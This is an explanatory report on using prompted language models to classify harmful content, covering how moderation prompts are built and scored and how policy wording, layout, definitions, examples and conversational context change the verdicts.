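# Classifying harmful content with prompted language models: how wording, reasoning and answer format change the verdict

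## What a moderation prompt contains and how its verdicts are scored

Content moderation means checking what people post on a platform, or type into a chatbot, against a set of rules. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can do part of this work. Someone gives the model a written rule (the policy), a post, and an instruction to decide whether the post breaks the rule. The model returns a verdict, which is a label such as "violates" or "does not violate". The main difference from the method most platforms used before is that nobody has to train the model on thousands of labeled examples first.

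### From labelled examples to written policies

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the music platform Spotify, describes the usual steps in the older method of moderation. Policy experts write the rules and turn them into guidelines, human annotators label posts by those guidelines, and engineers train a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) on the labels. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its output matches the annotators' decisions.

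Such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI noted in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It infers the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. If the rule changes, somebody must collect new labels and retrain the classifier, and Palla and colleagues point out that relabelling the old data is often impractical.

Gathering labels is also slow. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how this works at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Policy writers label a few hundred posts to set the standard. Training expert reviewers to match it takes a couple of months. They then produce a few hundred labels a week, often with several rounds of correction. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times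 as much.

The alternative, which Palla and colleagues named policy-as-prompt, puts the policy text in the model's instructions instead of training it on a labelled dataset. An edit to the text takes effect with the next post. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, are made for this. The developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model returns a classification with its reasoning. OpenAI recommends these models where harms are new or changing, or where a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier. The company has also published teen-safety policies formatted as prompts.

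OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In its own systems, small, fast classifiers select content for a larger reasoning model to examine. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google authors, describes a similar division of labour, with LLMs reserved for ambiguous cases such as sarcasm or complex harassment. The two methods can also be combined, as in the models that Liu and colleagues tested, which receive the policy in the prompt and further training on labelled cases.

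Perspective API, the best-known classifier of the older kind, will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the free online service in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and the comment systems of the New York Times and Vox Media used it. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It will not directly help users move to a replacement. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms turning to LLMs as Perspective closes.

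In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the tools under test as LLM-based. By June AI was doing about half of the company's content review, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a mistake and who decided.

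### The parts of a prompt

A moderation prompt has four parts, though they often run together on the page.

The instruction states the task. In an experiment at Spotify, Palla and colleagues told the model that it was a helpful content moderation assistant and should sort user input into categories. The policy came next, as a list of category names and descriptions.

The content is the post, plus any context the prompt's writer chooses to add. Liu and colleagues' sample prompt includes the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. Perspective scored a text without any such context and used only its first 501 characters, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation left out.

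The answer format specifies what the model must return. The Meta sample calls for step-by-step thinking followed by a short block of JSON (a machine-readable list of named fields), with one field for each policy and one for the conclusion. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes software that uses a simpler format. It places the policy in the system message (the standing instructions a model receives before any content) and appends a line requiring the reply to end in either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The Spotify experiment used a stricter method, constrained decoding, in which the software prevents the model from producing anything outside the permitted list of categories.

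Liu and colleagues write the whole arrangement as a conditional probability. In words, it is:

P(label | instruction, policy, content)

The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability that the model produces a certain label given everything to the right of the bar. The instruction includes the answer format. For a yes-or-no decision, the system flags the post if the probability of "violates" reaches a threshold, which engineers choose by testing values on posts whose correct labels they already have. If the model writes an analysis before its label, the analysis also goes to the right of the bar, because it is part of the model's input when the model produces the label.

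The policy enters this expression as a string of words, and the model has no separate access to the rule its author had in mind. Suppose a borderline post gets a probability of 0.52 under one wording of the policy and 0.47 under a paraphrase. With the threshold at 0.5, the verdict flips, although nobody meant to change the rule. A post that scored 0.98 would probably keep its verdict after the same edit. Small changes to a prompt can therefore change the verdicts on difficult cases without affecting the obvious ones. Palla and colleagues found individual verdicts changing between policy texts that differed in little more than punctuation or brevity.

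Chance and Chang give another reason to expect verdicts to change with the prompt. No policy in ordinary language can anticipate every case, so the model has to resolve the remaining ambiguity each time it classifies a post. For example, a rule against "attacks on a group" doesn't specify how to treat a bitter joke about that group. The model will still return a verdict, and the rest of the prompt may affect it.

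The probabilities also depend on the model, which the expression leaves out. If the provider replaces or retrains the model, they change even if the prompt doesn't. Jigsaw, for example, retrained its Perspective classifier without giving users version numbers they could hold fixed. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers later rescored a widely used set of test texts, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net drop of 49% in the number counted as toxic. They warn that LLM moderation is open to the same problem, since a provider can change a model without changing its name, and people keep no better track of their prompt versions.

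### Counting the errors

A tester measures how well a prompt works by running it on posts that people have already labelled and comparing the verdicts with those labels. For example, if 200 of 10,000 posts violate the policy, a prompt might correctly flag 160 of them and wrongly flag 490 harmless posts.

| | Prompt flags the post | Prompt passes the post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post violates the policy | 160 | 40 | 200 |
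| Post is harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful posts that the prompt flags, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, 160 out of 650, or about 25%. Precision is low despite the low false positive rate because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so 5% of the harmless posts is a larger number than 80% of the harmful ones.

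Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, is 94.7%. A prompt that never flags anything would miss all 200 violations but still score 98%, because it would be right about the other 9,800 posts. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide whenever violations are rare.

Two other measures correct for this. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number, twice their product divided by their sum, and it is high only when both are high. The working prompt gets 0.38 and the prompt that flags nothing gets 0. Kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels after allowing for the agreement that chance would produce:

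kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each flagged posts at random, at its actual overall rate. In the example, the reviewers flag 2% of posts and the prompt flags 6.5%, so they would agree by chance about 91.8% of the time. The observed 94.7% is only a little better, and kappa is 0.36. Kappa would be 1 for perfect agreement, and it is exactly 0 for the prompt that flags nothing.

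The mix of posts in the test matters as much as the choice of measure. If the same prompt is run on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless posts, with recall still at 80% and the false positive rate still at 5%, it flags 4,000 harmful posts and 250 harmless ones. Precision rises from 25% to 94% and F1 from 0.38 to 0.86, although the prompt is no better than before. Figures from a half-and-half test set are therefore a poor guide to precision on a real platform, where violations may be one post in fifty or far fewer. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the proportion of harmful posts, though they do depend on how hard the chosen posts are to classify. Moving the threshold to raise recall also tends to raise the false positive rate, so some studies fix the false positive rate at 1% and report recall at that level.

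Accuracy figures depend on what counts as a correct answer. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard against several policies at once, it counted an item as correct only if the model got the label right under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, and OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. This rule can produce much lower scores than marking each yes-or-no label separately. A model that was right 95% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would score about 60%.

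These numbers don't show which posts a prompt gets wrong. Two prompts could each produce the table above but err on entirely different posts, in which case they would disagree on 1,060 of the 10,000 posts despite having identical accuracy, recall and precision. This is called predictive multiplicity, where prompts or models perform about equally well overall but give different verdicts on the same items. A platform's dashboard would show no difference between the two prompts, even though the choice between them would determine whether some people's posts are removed.

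### Whose labels count as correct

The reference labels used for scoring come from people applying a definition of the harm, and that definition differs from one dataset to the next. Hartmann and colleagues explain that toxicity covers rude or unreasonable language in general, while hate speech targets people for protected characteristics such as race or religion. "You're an idiot, read the article" is arguably toxic but not hateful, whereas a politely worded claim that some ethnic group is unfit to vote is hateful but might not count as rude. If a prompt asks about toxicity and its verdicts are scored against hate speech labels, or the reverse, differences of definition will be counted as errors.

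Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Gervais and co-workers, who compared Perspective's scores on tweets from the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility. Even at the most favourable threshold, F1 reached only 0.33. Some of the disagreement is presumably classifier error, but Jigsaw designed Perspective to measure toxicity, which differs from political incivility. Jigsaw's labels also didn't quite fit its public definition of toxicity, which required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of the discussion. The annotation scheme let either condition suffice, so a classifier could match the labels perfectly and still depart from the published definition.

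People also disagree even when they share a definition. Kath and colleagues point out that human annotators reached only moderate agreement on a large dataset of mostly implicit toxicity, where the harm lies in what a sentence suggests. They also cite Yao and co-workers, who found that annotators with a strong tendency to put themselves down labelled significantly more messages as harmful, while those who scored as more rational tended to call the same messages neutral.

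Most test sets hide disagreement among annotators. If three of five annotators say a post violates the policy and two say it does not, a majority vote records "violates", and a model that answers "does not violate" is marked just as wrong as one that permits an open threat. Hartmann and colleagues argue that disagreement over a contested idea is information and that a good score should reflect it. Some datasets make that possible. The corpus that Chance and Chang used contains 300 posts with slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and the corpus keeps every label without naming a correct one. Chance and Chang could therefore compare models' verdicts with both a yes-or-no consensus and the share of annotators who took each side.

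When a test set keeps each annotator's labels, the agreement between annotators is the natural standard for judging the model. If two careful annotators agree with each other at a kappa of 0.6, a prompt that agrees with each of them at 0.6 is doing about as well as a third annotator would. A much higher score against the majority label may mean that the prompt reproduces the habits of that group of annotators, and another group using a different definition could mark the same verdicts quite differently.

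## Wording the policy and the question

A policy written for human moderators can go into a prompt unchanged, or someone can first rewrite it as bullet points, in fewer words or in plainer language. Palla and colleagues at Spotify measured how much such rewriting affects classification. Moderators had labelled each of 2,115 typed playlist requests from users as either harmless or one kind of violation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then classified the requests under six versions of the policy. The researchers ran each version five times and reported results for harmless requests and five kinds of violation: harm, self-harm, hate, sexual content and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions).

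### Six versions of one policy

The baseline version was the original policy text. The "punctuated" version had different punctuation, "structured" used sections and bullet points, "concise" and "verbose" had shorter and longer phrasing, and "annotator-friendly" put the rule in everyday language. The structured version had the highest accuracy and the verbose version the lowest. The table shows a short hate speech rule in both styles, modelled on Palla and colleagues' examples.

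| Part of the rule | Structured | Verbose |
|---|---|---|
| The ban | Content that incites hatred or violence is prohibited. | This policy is concerned with content that has the potential to incite or provoke hatred or violence. |
| The grounds | It targets people for their: • race • religion • disability | It applies in particular where the behaviour in question relates to attributes such as race, religion or disability. |
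| Examples | Prohibited: • calls for exclusion • dehumanising statements | The conduct covered includes, without being strictly limited to, advocating exclusion and making statements of a dehumanising nature. |

These rules differ slightly in meaning. Content that "has the potential to incite" hatred is a larger class than content that incites it. The verbose rule in the Spotify experiment also uses this phrase, so some of its extra errors may come from its breadth rather than its length. The concise version changes the original too, replacing traits "associated with systemic discrimination" with "marginalized traits". Paraphrasing a policy without slightly changing its meaning is hard, so such experiments nearly always measure the effects of both style and meaning.

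The punctuated and concise versions had almost the same average accuracy, 0.7890 and 0.7897, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Their accuracy within individual categories still differed, which is an example of the predictive multiplicity described earlier.

Scores for harmless requests and self-harm stayed fairly high and steady across the versions, while scores for the jailbreak, general harm and illegal goods categories varied a good deal. This may be because self-harm is a narrow subject with its own vocabulary, whereas "harm" overlaps with several neighbouring categories, so the verdict depends more on the wording.

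Palla and colleagues repeated the test on models of different sizes from several providers. Larger models were less sensitive to the style of the policy, but it still affected their results. On the most capable models they tried, the structured (bullet-point) and annotator-friendly (plain-language) versions had nearly the same average accuracy, but the annotator-friendly version was about five points more accurate on hate. A platform worried mainly about hate speech would have had reason to choose that version, even though the structured one did best overall on GPT-4o-mini.

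### Layout and file format

The policy can also go into the prompt in a data-exchange format. XML puts named tags around each part, JSON uses braces and quotation marks, and YAML relies mostly on indentation. Developers often choose a format for convenience, because the policy is already stored in a database or configuration file. Palla and colleagues compared plain text with all three and found that accuracy changed with the format, even though the policy stayed the same.

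Palla and colleagues cite two studies of even smaller changes. Sclar and co-workers (2024) found that capital letters and spacing alone can shift a model's results, and He and co-workers (2024) found substantial effects from using bullet points instead of paragraphs. This is probably partly because a model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An extra space or a capital letter can change that sequence even when a human reader wouldn't notice the difference. Different layouts also change how strongly the model connects each token with the others, but researchers cannot yet predict from this which layout will work best.

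Sclar and co-workers therefore recommend reporting results over a range of plausible formats instead of a single one. By the same reasoning, when a moderation team converts its policy from plain text to JSON, the effect is worth testing, even if no policy expert would consider the conversion a change.

### Extra words and extra content

The verbose policy's poor results seem to conflict with another of Palla and colleagues' experiments, in which average accuracy rose as the policy grew, though some categories benefited more than others. They started with a one-line description of each category and added facts and examples in steps until they had a full policy, much as platforms add to their rules when new kinds of abuse appear. For hate, the one-line version covered requests that incite violence or hatred on a list of grounds. More detailed versions mentioned slurs, calls for violence or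 exclusion, and dehumanising statements, and the fullest one added the promotion of hate groups and their symbols.

The two results are compatible because the full policy added information that helps the model decide, while the wordier rule only added length. If a user requests a playlist cover showing a hate group's emblem, the one-line rule leaves the model to work out whether an emblem incites hatred. The full version lists such symbols, which settles the question. A wordier version of the one-line rule leaves it open and gives the model more text to process. Levy and co-workers found that length itself can reduce performance, well before an input reaches the maximum a model accepts. A sentence in a policy is probably padding if removing it wouldn't change the verdict on any post.

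However, adding content to a definition does not help every model. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research papers, platform rules, official documents and chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements, such as the target, the trait under attack, the possible consequences and the exceptions. They built new definitions from these elements, keeping the wording of each element fixed, and tested them on three small models released between 2022 and 2024. Each of the three test sets had 3,901 texts, about 68% of them hateful.

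The table gives results for HateCheck, a set of artificial test sentences. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for harmless ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows the scores when the prompt also includes a list of protected traits, the possible consequences of hate speech and a statement that hate can be implied.

| Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best core definition | Core definition with additions |
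|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B) | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 76.0 |
| Mistral (7B) | 78.6 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 75.4 |

Llama-3 did best with no definition at all, Mistral with the longest one and Flan-T5 with something in between. Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck was in Llama-3's training data, which would make its score without a definition less impressive. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, Llama-3 scored slightly higher with the dataset's own definition than with none, 73.9 against 72.1. All three models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so which definition suited each model matters less than the lack of a common pattern.

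Definitions also changed which errors the models made. Llama-3 tended to over-flag, and adding a definition made it miss less hate but raise more false alarms. Mistral tended to under-flag, and a definition reduced its false alarms. Individual clauses had more predictable effects. A clause explaining that some offensive remarks are not hate speech cut Mistral's errors on harmless sentences that resemble hate from 34.8% to 23.3%. But adding that clause to the long definition in the table's last column lowered the overall score from 81.7 to 78.6. An exception written to fix one kind of error can evidently create others, so anyone who adds one should also check posts it was not written for.

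One comparison nearly isolates the effect of wording from that of content. The third dataset, a collection of real social media posts, has its own definition, which contains the same elements as Melis and colleagues' basic definition in different words. Llama-3 scored 74.2 with one and 70.7 with the other. The other two models' scores differed between the definitions by about one point or less.

### How much of this comes from vague prompts

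Researchers call such shifts prompt sensitivity. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that much of it comes from prompts that never properly state the task. Many studies use a prompt style from the 2020 GPT-3 paper. A prompt might be a film review followed by "Sentiment:", with no instruction or list of permitted answers. The researcher then compares the probabilities the model assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next word, and takes the more probable word as the verdict.

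A model might continue such a text in almost any way, so both label words can be very unlikely. With minimal prompts, Pecher and colleagues found label probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. When both probabilities are negligible, a slight change to the prompt can reverse which one is larger, and that counts as a change of verdict.

To test the argument, they compared ten minimal prompts with ten that gave a clear instruction and named the possible labels. They used seven datasets covering sentiment, news topics, emotions and multiple-choice questions, and ten models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across the minimal prompts and by only 2 to 3% across the clear ones. Average accuracy was only 3% higher with the clear prompts, so their main benefit was more consistent results.

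Clear instructions did not completely solve the problem. When the researchers scored models by label probability on the news topics, every model did worse with clear instructions than with minimal prompts. The results also varied more in several cases, mostly with base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Using an instruction-trained model and adding two labelled examples per category removed most of the remaining variation.

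The argument explains less of what happens in moderation. Palla and colleagues' prompts stated the task, described every category and ruled out any answer not on the list, yet the six versions still performed differently. Llama-3's gap of three and a half points between two equivalent definitions also arose with a clear yes-or-no question. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that other studies with well-specified prompts, including Sclar and co-workers', found large effects too. In their own experiment, they tested rewrites of whole prompts but not category descriptions or changes of a few words or characters, which are the edits a policy team makes most often.

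A moderation policy can also be vague about hard cases. The prompt may say that the answer must be "hate" or "not hate" but give no guidance on the case raised by Chance and Chang's argument, a bitter joke about a group. The improvement as Spotify's policy grew suggests that filling such gaps helps too. On this evidence, naming the task and the labels should remove the largest swings, and ruling on known hard cases should remove some of the rest, though a few points of variation will probably remain.

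### Definitions, label names and examples

A prompt can convey what a category means through its definition, its name and any labelled examples. These usually agree, so a correct verdict doesn't show that the model used the definition. It might have relied on the usual meaning of a name like "harassment", or copied the label of a similar example.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), Mishra, Gupta and colleagues tested models on American news reports of protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan and sentences from party platforms. To make the label names and definitions conflict, they moved every definition to a different label, so that the description of a rally might appear under "march". A model would then call a rally a "march" if it followed the definitions, or a "rally" if it went by the usual meaning of the names.

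Mistral-7B, a small, freely downloadable model, rarely followed the definitions. Over ten such rearrangements, its answers matched the moved definition for 10.8% of the protest reports and kept the original label for 55.8%. For party platforms, which had 49 categories, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%. For the Pakistani reports they were 12.9% and 20.9%, and most of the remaining answers matched neither. In a smaller test, Llama-3.3-70B, which has ten times as many parameters, still followed the moved definitions for only about a quarter of the protest reports and of the Pakistani reports, and for none of the party platforms.

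This test is harsh, because a human annotator who found the description of a rally under "march" might well assume a mistake and ignore the description. Moderation policies rarely swap two categories. They more often define an ordinary category narrowly or broadly, for example by limiting harassment to repeated unwanted contact, which would exclude a single insult. Mishra and colleagues did not test such changes, but their result still gives a reason to suspect that a familiar name will pull verdicts towards its everyday meaning. A policy writer can reduce that risk by choosing a name that fits the definition.

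Fine-tuning two models on labelled texts (training them further on a particular task) made them more accurate, but also more likely to keep the original labels when the definitions were moved. They did so 5 to 29 points more often on all three datasets, and their adherence to the moved definitions rose reliably in only one of the six cases, by two points. If a platform trains a model on last year's decisions and then edits the policy, the model could likewise be accurate on old posts but respond little to the edit.

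Examples influenced the verdict more than definitions did. Mishra and colleagues searched the training data for the texts most similar to the one under review and put them in the prompt with their labels. On the Pakistani reports, this raised Mistral's F1 from 0.55 with definitions alone to 0.77. Randomly chosen examples lowered it. On the two datasets where Mistral's gain was large, a simple program with no language model achieved between 74% and 93% of that gain by taking the most common label among the retrieved examples. Much of the benefit therefore came from the labels of similar cases and not from a better reading of the policy.

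The researchers then swapped the example labels for two common categories, such as assassination and terrorism, but left the definitions correct. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 on the Pakistani reports fell from 0.81 to 0.43. When they swapped the definitions but kept the old labels on the examples, F1 under the new definitions was 0.39, and relabelling the examples to match raised it to 0.79. Anyone who changes a rule in a moderation prompt should also recheck every example in it, because an example left over from the old policy can outweigh the new text.

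### The question and the comment being answered

Some prompts contain only a question and a sentence or two of definition, with no long policy. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) tested how much the verdict depends on that question, using newer models than the studies above and large collections of human-labeled online conversations.

Asking "Is this toxic?" rather than "Is this hate speech?" had a very large effect. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, answered both questions about every post in a set of conversations from Reddit and the social network Gab. Earlier researchers had found these conversations by searching for hateful keywords and had labelled them for hate speech.

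| Posts flagged by Haiku | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| All posts, toxicity question | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| All posts, hate speech question | 14.8% | 41.0% |
| Posts labelled not hateful, toxicity question | 33.1% | 37.5% |
| Posts labelled not hateful, hate speech question | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| Posts that people labelled hateful | 23.6% | 43.3% |

Many of the extra flags are correct answers to the toxicity question and are false positives only when a platform uses that question to enforce a rule against hate. On Reddit, using it that way would raise the false positive rate almost sixfold. The hate speech question flagged noticeably fewer Reddit posts than people had labelled hateful.

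Giving a model the same question as the human raters does not guarantee that their verdicts will agree. On 1.25 million comments from news sites, Haiku received the same four answer options and definitions that the original crowd raters had used. The raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Haiku flagged 22.3%.

Many of these false alarms came from comments that address someone as "you". Replies deep in a discussion use "you" more often, so toxicity rose with each level of reply according to Haiku's verdicts but fell slightly according to the raters' labels. On a sample of about 60,000 comments, the two trends differed by 1.24 percentage points per level. Yue used this gap to judge whether a better-worded question could remove the error.

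Changing the prompt mostly failed to close the gap linked to the word "you". Stating the definitions in the third person, with a note that any "you" referred to another reader, left the gap about the same. Turning the question into a yes-or-no choice narrowed it only a little, as did reversing the order of the answers. The most direct remedy, an instruction that addressing someone as "you" is not in itself toxic, widened it by 0.26 points. Perhaps the instruction drew more attention to the word, but the cause is unclear from the experiment. Eight labelled examples slightly improved Haiku's overall agreement with the raters, from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.27, but widened the gap by 0.29 points.

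Tests like these need a baseline, because verdicts can change even when the prompt does not. When Yue ran the same prompt on the same sample in a later batch, 2.4% of Haiku's flags changed. A rewording that alters 3% of verdicts has therefore changed little more than a second run might. Palla and colleagues ran each version five times, which guards against mistaking this variation for an effect of the wording.

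A prompt's author also has to decide whether to show the parent comment, the one being replied to. Showing it seems an obvious improvement, since "you would say that" could be friendly or hostile depending on what came before. In an earlier project, five human raters who could see the parent called 1.2% of a set of news-site replies toxic, while the original raters, who saw each reply alone, had called 7.2% toxic. The two groups were different people, so context may not account for the whole drop.

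Showing the parent did not bring the models closer to the raters. Haiku's gap from the raters' trend, measured among replies only, grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. The gap for Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model, stayed the same, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model that had shown almost no gap, now showed one. Every prompt included the instruction to rate "the reply only".

Showing the parent comment also affected how the models judged replies to toxic comments compared with replies to civil ones. Without the parent, Haiku flagged 68% of the toxic replies to toxic comments and 65% of the toxic replies to civil ones. With it, Haiku flagged 69% and 73%, so it was more likely to flag a toxic reply when the parent was civil. Qwen flagged 17% and 27% with the parent. The parent had the opposite effect on human raters. Raters who saw only the reply were 2.5 times as likely to judge it toxic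 if it responded to a toxic comment as if it responded to a civil one, and raters who also saw the parent were 3.4 times as likely.

A moderation prompt may still need to include context, because some rules cannot be applied without it. For example, a comment can break a ban on endorsing violence just by saying "agreed" under someone else's threat. But a team that adds the parent comment should score the prompt against labels from people who also saw it. Raters who saw only "agreed" would have called it harmless, so a prompt that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong.

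## Checking that the model applies the rule it was given

Rewording a policy can change a model's verdicts even when the rule is meant to stay the same. A model can also keep giving the same verdicts after the rule changes. Suppose two rules agree on 80 of 100 posts and disagree on the other 20. A model that always follows the first rule, whichever rule is in the prompt, scores 100% under the first and 80% under the second. Both scores look respectable, and only the verdicts on the 20 disputed posts show that the model is ignoring the prompt.

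Most benchmarks can't show whether a model applies the rule it was given, because they keep the rule fixed and give each post one label. That label often combines several questions. A comment may be labeled harmful because it is full of slurs, because its author wants someone hurt, or because it explains how to hurt them, and the label doesn't record which reason applied.

### Three criteria for the same text

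In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) separated these questions into three short policies, which they called criteria. Under the surface-wording criterion, a text is unsafe if sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. Under the intent criterion, it is unsafe if the author personally endorses or urges harmful behaviour. Under the instructions criterion, it is unsafe if it gives methods or details that a reader could copy, but a text that only asks for them is safe.

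They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3.1-70B and the small Qwen2.5-7B, using a separate call for each criterion. All four makers have newer models. The texts came from four moderation datasets, including 20,000 online comments from Civil Comments and 5,000 items from ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots.

The datasets had no separate labels for the three criteria, so the researchers had to derive them. GPT-4.1, which was not one of the models under test, scored every text from 0 to 10 on six properties without seeing the criteria:

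| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| f1 | Sensitive or offensive words |
| f2 | Harm as a subject |
| f3 | The author's support for what the text describes, or pressure to do it |
| f4 | Steps, methods or procedures |
| f5 | Vivid, concrete detail |
| f6 | The author's distance from the subject, through criticism or neutral reporting |

Fixed formulas then turned these scores, which Zhang and colleagues call DECO, into a label for each criterion. The formula for intent is:

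unsafe if f2 > 3 and f3 > 3 and f3 − f6 > 2

To be labeled unsafe, a text must be about something harmful, its author must support that harm, and the support must clearly outweigh any distance the author takes from it. One ToxicChat user wrote that his wife wanted to weigh more than 600 pounds and asked what he could say to encourage her. The text scored 5 for harm, 7 for support and 1 for distance. Support exceeds distance by 6, so the label is unsafe. A news report of an assault might score 8 for harm but 1 for support and 9 for distance, so it would be labeled safe.

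The surface-wording label requires only that f1 be above 2. The instructions label requires f2 above 3 and either f4 or f5 above 4. The instructions formula is a little loose, because a gory scene in a novel could score high on harm and vivid detail without teaching anyone a method.

### What the benchmark scores hid

The models mostly did well on the datasets' original labels, which merge different kinds of harm. The table compares their recall on Civil Comments under those labels with their recall under each criterion.

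| Model | Original labels | Surface wording | Intent | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Gemini caught 92% of the comments originally labelled harmful but only a quarter of those labelled harmful in intent. Its accuracy on intent was still 92%, because such comments were rare and it correctly left nearly all the others unflagged. The two models with the best benchmark results had the lowest recall for intent. All four models caught most of the comments with severe wording, but they also flagged many with mild or joking language.

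Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's verdicts on the same text under two criteria, because recall under one criterion doesn't show whether the verdict depends on that criterion. They counted a pair as correct only if both verdicts were right. They scored texts that should get the same label under both criteria separately from texts that should get different labels. A model that ignores the criterion can do well on the first group but gets every pair in the second group wrong. The table gives the share of correct pairs for intent and instructions.

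| Model | Civil Comments, labels match | Civil Comments, labels differ | ToxicChat, labels match | ToxicChat, labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Random guessing would get both verdicts right in a quarter of the pairs. On pairs whose labels differ, the models did about that well on Civil Comments and worse on ToxicChat. Judging by the accuracy figures, the two criteria disagree on only about one in ten Civil Comments texts, so a single score for all pairs would have looked excellent.

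The ToxicChat results are harder to interpret because the models also got many of the matching pairs wrong. Gemini and Llama scored nearly the same on the differing pairs, but Gemini mostly missed unsafe texts, while Llama more often flagged safe ones.

One of Llama's errors was on the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" The question expresses a wish to commit murder, so it is unsafe under the intent criterion. It contains no method, and under the instructions criterion, text that only requests guidance is explicitly safe. Llama answered "unsafe" for both. A chatbot company might well want to block this question, but it would need a rule other than the instructions criterion. If a platform used that criterion to find posts that teach people to commit crimes, errors like this would fill its review queue with questions.

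Another user asked which piracy websites to avoid. The question is safe under both criteria, but Llama called it unsafe under the instructions criterion, apparently because it was about piracy.

### How far to trust the derived labels

These results depend on labels derived from GPT-4.1's scores, using thresholds that the researchers chose. To check the labels, five people with a background in language-processing research labelled 200 of the texts, chosen to include many on which the criteria give different verdicts. Their majority verdict matched the derived label for 82% of texts on surface wording, 84% on intent and 98% on instructions. Pairs of annotators agreed less often, at 70%, 71% and 83%. However, that comparison counted it as a disagreement when one annotator answered "uncertain" and the other "safe" or "unsafe", whereas the comparison with the derived labels excluded uncertain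 answers.

Label errors can't plausibly explain the lowest paired scores of 6 or 7%. Even if the derived label was wrong in every case of disagreement, at most about 18% of the intent and instructions pairs would contain an error (16% plus 2%), so a model that applied both criteria properly would still get more than 80% right. Stricter thresholds changed the figures only slightly, to 11% for Gemini and 4% for Llama.

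The low recall for intent on Civil Comments is a less certain finding. Comments with harmful intent are so rare in that dataset that occasional labelling errors could account for many of the "unsafe" labels. Some of those labels are also debatable. For example, at least one model missed a comment that called Somali immigrants in Canada unsuccessful and often violent, and asked why the country would want more of them. The comment is plainly hostile to a group, but the prompt defined harmful intent as endorsing or urging "real-world sensitive behaviours", and it is not obvious what behaviour the comment urges, so "safe" is a defensible verdict under the prompt.

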